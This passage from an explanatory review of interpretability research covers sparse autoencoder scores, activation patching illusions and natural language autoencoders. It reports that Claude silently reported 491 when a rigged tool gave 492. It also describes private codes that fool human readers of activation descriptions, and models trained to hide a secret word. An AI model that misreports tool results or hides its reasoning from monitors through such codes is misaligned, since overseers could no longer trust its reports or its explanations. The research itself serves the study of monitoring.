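*d* = 0.8*s* + 0.6*u*

where training can choose *u* freely among the directions perpendicular to *s*. The learned direction can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that has nothing to do with its starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02.

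Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is less than one in 10<sup>315</sup>. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder must succeed by combining nearly random directions. But the calculation rules out only a close match, and a similarity of 0.6 may well be enough for a feature to be useful. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These small drops support their conclusion, although even a limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of 0.31 with a chosen feature.

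Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen decoder's random directions so that they varied in the same way as the model's real activations, which gives this baseline some information about the model. With directions drawn uniformly, the baseline's probing score was 0.669 instead of 0.692.

If good and bad autoencoders get the same score, the score is not evidence that an autoencoder is good or that its features are meaningless. Both groups accept this. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict against autoencoders. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones, and their entropy results suggest that autoencoders do learn more from trained models.

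### Which scores still discriminate

Several studies from 2026 examined interpretability scores. The level of a score is particularly hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, analysed 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for features of the language model GPT-2. The software that prepared the test put an average of 3.6 marks on the incorrect examples and 1.9 on the correct ones. A rule that was given the number of marks on the incorrect examples, and only counted marks, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without using the labels, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

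This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the cue, the average score of the only model tested without it did not change. The study also does not show that published rankings are wrong. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 sounds much less impressive next to the 0.97 achieved by a rule that ignores the explanation, so researchers should report both scores.

Scores for individual features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores depended less on the autoencoder's design than on the combined effect of the text collection, the random sample of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. With detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one random sample of passages overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict.

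Fuzzing was the least reliable score overall. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels without changing their meaning, stable differences between features accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in fuzzing scores, compared with 82–93% for detection. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but its unreliability matters less for their results because they compared averages over 100 features, which are much more stable than individual scores, and also reported detection.

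*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the most useful audit for someone choosing between autoencoders. It examines SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder to see how much the result varied by chance. Between two single runs, differences below about 0.016 in interpretability and 0.035 in one-feature probing were not reliable. By this rough guide, the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found for interpretability is probably real, while the similar gap for probing could be noise.

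Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Better autoencoders got higher probing scores, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 when the tasks involved features the autoencoder was expected to learn. Chanin advises against using two other tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Spurious correlation removal deletes the features associated with an irrelevant cue and measures how much less a biased classifier depends on that cue. At its usual setting, it ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class. When it deleted 50 or more features, its scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer.

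The most reliable score was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It separated very different designs well but had trouble with variants of the same design. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish such variants with any confidence: four measures of reconstruction, the larger probing test with one or five features, and the combined editing score. The automated interpretability score was not one of the seven, and it can't be checked on artificial data of this kind because there is no text for a label to describe.

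Reconstruction measures are best at distinguishing trained sparse autoencoders from random baselines, but they do not necessarily measure what an investigator cares about. In some language models, almost all the variance in a layer lies along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained.

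Features can become less dependable as reconstruction improves. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 features stayed active when a passage was paraphrased. Raising the number of active features in TopK autoencoders from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the rate at which rare features stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Someone who wants to use a rare feature to trigger warnings would do better to measure this rate directly.

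The most promising measure for telling trained networks from random ones is whether a feature reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the feature labels could still get high detection scores.

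Stability is also somewhat related to what the network computes. Deleting stable features harmed GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. But Delisle and Tan found that the individual features whose deletion did the most harm were often unstable. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 did not reappear in a second run, because each autoencoder had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 reappeared in the affected models. Without this correction, a researcher who selects the most important features of a single autoencoder may therefore be labelling features that depend on its random start.

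## Activation patching that creates the effect it seems to find

Saliency maps, attention weights and feature labels mostly describe a network as it runs undisturbed. Activation patching changes an internal state and records what happens to the output, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude. If the output changes as predicted, the state seems to carry the relevant information. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a patch can also produce the predicted change by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

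### Copying a state from one run to another

A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which part of the model retrieves the city, a researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and stores the activations of one component, such as a layer. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, but replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

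A component usually holds many other things as well, so researchers often copy only the part of its state that lies along one direction. Let *h*<sub>E</sub> and *h*<sub>C</sub> be the activations for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and *v* a direction of length 1. The dot product *v* · *h* measures how far a state extends along *v*. The patched state is

*h*<sub>patched</sub> = *h*<sub>C</sub> + (*v* · *h*<sub>E</sub> − *v* · *h*<sub>C</sub>) *v*

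It has the Eiffel Tower's value along *v* and the Colosseum's values in all perpendicular directions.

The researcher rarely knows in advance which direction to copy, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by repeatedly adjusting *v* to make the patch produce the desired answer more reliably.

A successful patch shows what the patched state causes, but the network may never reach that state on its own. The experiment may therefore not show what the network's ordinary states cause, which is what the researcher wants to know. A successful patch still looks like the strongest kind of evidence because it tests a prediction made beforehand. If patching changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the patched state has clearly influenced the answer, whereas the network may not use a feature even when its label fits.

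### An example with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden neurons have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃, which equals *x*. They call the first neuron disconnected because it varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant because it could change the output but is always 0. The third neuron passes the input to the output.

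Suppose we run the network on *x* = 1 and copy in the component from a run on *x* = 5 along the direction *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons. The components of the two states along *v* are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Their difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by *v* gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the state (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

| Copied from the run on *x* = 5 | Hidden state | Output |
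|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction has the same effect on the output as patching the third neuron, even though the third neuron still holds its old value of 1. The patch turns a difference in the disconnected neuron into activity in the dormant one. Copying these two neurons in full doesn't change the output, because the dormant neuron then keeps its usual value of 0.

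### The same effect in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which each component adds its output.

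The multilayer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8, a block of 3,072 activations, sits between these two groups of heads. The earlier research had found that it contributed little to this task, but it is a likely place for the illusion. A table of weights reduces its 3,072 activations to the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected. Activity in the remaining dimensions could write the name signal, even if it normally doesn't.

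Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on sentences with new names and wording, copying the activation along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. Before patching, it averaged about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1 for the correct name. A fall of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

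| Copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

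Copying the whole MLP state made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but copying only one direction of that state removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers took out the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect when copied alone. The patch also made the MLP's output depend strongly on the order of the names, which had hardly affected it before.

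As a control, the researchers gave the MLP random weights, used DAS to find a direction in its activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching along the original direction did. DAS can therefore find a direction that affects the model's output even in an MLP that has learned nothing, as long as the MLP sits between the heads that send the signal and those that read it.

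The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. Patching it changed more answers, and it also matched what was known about the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues separately calculated which direction would most strongly shift the attention of the name-copying heads from one name to the other. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to the learned direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also confirmed that the heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the learned direction. Everything that earlier layers compute at the final word must pass through the residual stream, so no signal there can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in such bottlenecks and checking what a direction does beyond changing the output. Their checks relied on a detailed earlier study of the task, which researchers investigating a new behaviour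 would not have.

An intervention can also appear harmless in one context but alter behaviour in another, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). The paper recommends testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they push states from their natural values.

### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They regard such directions as discoveries about how a network represents information. A network's states naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction will usually have a disconnected part.

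They demonstrate this with the third neuron, which both sides accept as genuine. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test that removes the disconnected part would reject the genuine neuron.

This result depends on not rescaling the direction. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1, as in the original experiments, makes the output 5, so the neuron passes. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling in a footnote but wrongly expect it to strengthen their case. Their doubt about the test is still justified in this example, because the mixed direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The test doesn't single out the mixed direction in either version. The output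 here is a single number, so removing the disconnected part and rescaling always leaves the same direction. The MLP in GPT-2 writes 768 numbers, which gives the test more chance to distinguish directions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage fall in the logit difference may not matter. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 gave the correct name far higher odds than in that example. A 46.7% fall from its average logit difference lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads write the name signal, so one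 component that accounts for half of the difference would look important.

The two sides largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they could change about 70% of the answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP. The two sides disagree about what the MLP contains. It might hold two signals about the names that normally cancel out, in which case a patch along one direction would reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that their data allow this but find it unlikely, partly because a random MLP gives the same result. They expect to find such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all of these MLPs contained canceling signals.

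They also concede that the labels in the three-neuron network are somewhat arbitrary. If we describe its hidden state with rotated axes, the mixed direction becomes the one that carries the signal. Calling a direction illusory in a real model therefore assumes that components such as MLPs and attention heads are the right units of explanation.

Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined the original team for the conference version of its paper. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add in that version that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

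### When a part has more effect than the whole

Copying the validated direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, but copying the whole residual stream lowered it by only 123.6%, even though the whole stream contains that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that learned directions usually have a larger effect than the whole state, mainly because of the objective used to train them.

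Suppose that changing the input moves a state by Δ, and let *w* be the gradient of the output with respect to that state. For small changes,

effect of copying the whole state ≈ *w* · Δ

effect of copying along *v* ≈ (*w* · *v*)(*v* · Δ)

If we divide the state into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

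For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does copying along (1, 0), the direction in which the input moved the state. Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and *w*, about (0.92, 0.38), changes the output by 1.21, and copying along the direction perpendicular to that changes it by −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it also moves the state along the second coordinate, which the input leaves unchanged but the output depends on. If *w* is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the new halfway direction changes the output by 0.5. This is the same illusion as before, with a disconnected first coordinate and a dormant second one.

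DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. This loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, so training favours a direction that pushes the output further than a real change of input would.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on 14 language models. They first patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.6 and 3.0 times the effect. They then trained again from the same starting directions, but replaced cross-entropy with a squared error that targeted the effect of changing the input. The results differed from that target by a median of 3%. Only the objective had changed, so this is good evidence that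 it causes most of the excess.

In six of the smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with the state at one other part of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input, but about one in ten exceeded 43%.

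Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers report every learned effect next to the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. They also recommend attributing any excess to the training objective, and not concluding that the network uses the site if copying the whole state has no effect. The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails this check, since its effect is 46.7% and the whole state's is −8%. But the check compares only the sizes of effects. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction and the whole state both give 5, so the mixed direction would pass. An excess also doesn't show that a direction is meaningless, because the validated direction has one too.

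### How often patches take the wrong route

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this problem with a known ground truth by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' answers did not change, but a patch could activate them. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which patches depended on them.

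One task was to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she". When the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the pathways. On a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal was strong, but 47–76% in the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

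Checking whether a patched state looked normal did not help. On the "he" or "she" task, patches that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to leave the state closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen had more success when they forced neurons in later layers back into their normal range and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared.

In unmodified models, this test found heavy reliance on unusual activity in at most 0.8% of the successes of standard patching methods, including ordinary DAS. This result is evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80–94% of the wrong-route successes that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

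The low figure is also compatible with the widespread excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz found. Patching along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state does, so it can produce an excess without extreme activations.

The results were more concerning when Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious direction for the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS still succeeded occasionally, and about 30% of these successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. They call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

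### Locating a fact and steering an answer

A successful patch can show what would make the model output "Rome" without showing where the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower. For example, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find MLP directions in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when patched. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of those directions, and copying the whole MLP state had almost no effect.

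Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment because the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model return the other sentence's answer, and it would probably fail on any other pair. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents locations in general. But we still can't infer where a fact is from a successful patch, since these patches succeeded too.

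The same reasoning explains a puzzle about editing facts permanently. The editing method ROME adds a small correction to *W*, the table of weights that produces an MLP's output. For a state *h*, the correction adds (*b* · *h*)*a* to the output, where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers chosen for the new fact. A patch along *v* adds (*v* · *h*<sub>source</sub> − *v* · *h*)*Wv*, where *h*<sub>source</sub> is the state it copies from. Both add a fixed list of numbers (*a* or *Wv*), multiplied by an amount that depends on the state.

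Makelov and colleagues found that a slightly generalised patch, whose vector need not have length 1, closely imitated ROME in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL. When they removed the disconnected part of this patch, it almost completely stopped working. This may be why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it, since the edit can create a new route to the answer whichever layer held the old one.

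If a researcher only wants to correct a fact, creating a new route through the model is not necessarily a flaw, because an edit is supposed to change the model. She needs to test whether the new answer appears reliably, whether related answers change with it and whether unrelated ones stay the same. To claim that the model stores the fact in a layer, she needs evidence about how the model normally works, such as the effect of copying the layer's whole state. The distinction between changing a model and explaining it also applies to newer ways of steering, such as editing an English description of a model's activations.

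This also matters for safety, because developers might train an edit to stop a model from behaving harmfully and see the behaviour disappear in tests. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the edit may suppress the behaviour through a route the network does not normally use for it, leaving the original mechanism in place. They did not test such edits, and they measured only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

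## Activations described in English by natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English, whereas a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into features that still need labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write these descriptions and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores. A high score means that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain that information too.

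### From an activation to text and back

In this method, an activation is the whole list of numbers that one layer of a language model produces for one token. Two modified copies of the model process it in turn.

1. The verbaliser receives a prompt that asks for a description of an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one word's embedding in the prompt. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs.
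2. The reconstructor reads these paragraphs, without access to the original activation, and outputs a list of numbers of the same length.

If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

over many activations. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

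where *h̄* is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than someone who always guesses the average. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from that guess.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

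This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many pieces of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next word. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the lists. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During reinforcement learning, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) keeps the verbaliser's word choices close to those it learned in the warm start. By the end of training, the versions for three Claude models had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

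Even before reinforcement learning begins, the descriptions sound like accounts of a model's thinking, because the verbaliser has learned to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Their plausibility is therefore not evidence that reconstruction training has made them accurate.

### Perfect recovery from false sentences

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers and has four possible states, one for each kind of text that the model might be reading. A verbaliser and a reconstructor could settle on this code:

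| State | What the model is reading | Description | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A recipe | "This is a poem" | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | A poem | "This is a contract" | (0, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | A contract | "This is a weather report" | (−1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | A weather report | "This is a recipe" | (0, −1) |

All four descriptions are false, but each state has a different one, so the reconstructor can learn which state goes with which description, and the FVE is 1. Four different true descriptions would get the same score. If the verbaliser always wrote "This text is in English", which is true, the reconstructor could only guess the average, (0, 0), and the FVE would be 0. The score depends on whether the descriptions distinguish the states, not on whether they are true.

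Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let *V* be the verbaliser and σ any rule that swaps texts one for one. If a new verbaliser applies the rule to its descriptions and a new reconstructor reverses it before reading them, then

*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

All reconstructions and any scores computed from them stay the same, but a person reading the text now finds different claims in it. The proof shows that such codes are possible but doesn't show that training produces them.

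Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But the check would not detect the code in the table. "This is a poem" would still be false after translation, and a reconstructor that can process French could still recover the recipe state from it.

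Codes of this kind arise in at least one artificial setting. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, generated simple stories and marketplace scenes from templates, so the correct content was always known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In the parts of the text with such codes, changing a claim noticeably harmed the reconstruction 53–89% of the time. With a separately trained reconstructor, this fell to 8–23%, so most of the code was private to the original pair. Evidence from larger models is mixed. Denamganaï tested two of the autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found signs of a private code in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

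### Identifying a state and describing it

A description can also mislead without any code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses the philosophers' distinction between picking something out and describing it to make an argument about these scores. Suppose a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to identify the activation. An investigator wants to know whether the model is deciding to soften bad news, but that claim might add nothing to the reconstruction. If someone deleted it, or replaced it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the change in wording affected the reconstruction.

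An intervention tests a prediction about what the model will do. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude, their explanation would have failed if the answer had stayed "Austin". Reconstruction involves no such prediction, so it cannot refute a claim about the activation's role.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the truth of a claim affects the reconstruction. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But the pattern was noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld, who make the argument about identification, reply that all the deleted claims concerned the input text, not the model's reasoning. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. We would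 expect both results if claims raise the score by being close to the text's content, since true claims are usually the closest.

This reply is a convincing account of what the score measures. Closeness still helps an investigator, because a description that is roughly on topic can tell her where to look, but it is much less useful if she needs to rely on a specific claim. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, one at a time, and found that only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test was not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, a similar procedure detected that topic only 28% of the time.

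In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood directly tested a claim about the model's reasoning. Users stated an opinion before asking Qwen or Gemma a question, and Sood ran the question again without the opinion to see whether it had changed the answer. Sood then added a sentence to each description, saying either that the opinion had swayed the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion. Over 200 descriptions per model, the true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, and both did worse than an unrelated sentence. The reconstructors had probably seen few sentences like these in training, so they might learn to use them with more training. But as trained, they did not reward the verbaliser for reporting whether the opinion had made a difference.

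The activations contained at least some information about whether the model had been swayed. In one set of trials, the prompt claimed that most people had chosen a particular answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations ranked a swayed case above an unswayed one 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a classifier trained on the descriptions (guessing would give 50%). The gap was much smaller for other kinds of influence.

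### Training that starts from false descriptions

Denamganaï also cites an experiment that tests, in a real language model, whether descriptions can reconstruct activations without being true. The experimenters trained two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they asked Claude to find the relevant features of each text and then write related nonsense in which every statement was false. For example, Claude's description of a workshop on Latin American textile art said the craft originated in Portuguese fishing villages.

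After the autoencoders were trained, Claude judged the claims in their descriptions of 1,000 new texts. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, and partly true claims got partial credit.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
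| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder trained on false descriptions eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's descriptions became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

Reinforcement learning did remove text that was merely useless. In another run, every description in the warm start ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping to identify any of them, whereas even a false sentence can help identify an activation if it varies with the activation.

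The experiment used only one small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's own set-up for that model. Claude also nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly in the false descriptions, and a version trained only on the paragraph about that word reached an FVE of 0.67. A few true words may therefore account for most of the reconstruction, without the false claims acting as a code. Even so, a reader cannot tell from the score that nearly all the other claims are false.

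The descriptions from Anthropic's version for Claude Opus 4.6 were much more accurate, especially about general themes. An automated judge found that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about specific details. This version had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either version in the Qwen experiment. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed, but it does not support the idea that a higher FVE means more truthful descriptions.

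Researchers call the invented specifics confabulations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text about the performer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly reflected that the text was about to give a real name, but it offered three wrong names.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, a combined measure of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims.

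A natural language autoencoder's description can get most of its specifics wrong and still show what kind of text the model was reading. A language model that saw only the descriptions answered classification questions about the original texts correctly 79–86% of the time, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

### Findings confirmed by other methods

The best case for the method comes from investigations in which it suggested something researchers could then check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, in one case Russian. In that case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian.

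The researchers found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that Claude had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples, which provided evidence for the hypothesis. The method was suitable for generating that hypothesis because it is hard to think of a question that would have led them to it if they had not already suspected something about the user's language.

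In another case, Claude used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that result instead of the tool's. Attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly internal features affect an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graphs don't settle whether "deception" is the right word.

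The researchers can also test a description by editing it. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to ones about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with the new rhyme. Adding the difference can therefore change the output, but, as with activation patching, it may do so by a route that Claude does not normally use. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6, though it worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers chose the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

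In the first editing experiment, inserting "mouse" might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this weakness. Its system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common than a random change to the activation did. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection between the activation and the choice, but they object to calling the activation a belief, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond in the same way. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

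Descriptions can also recover facts that are absent from the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They described the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. This is stronger evidence than a description that merely sounds right, because the experimenters knew the secret words and could check the answers.

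### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read descriptions for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. In their tests, recurring claims were more often true. They use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means.

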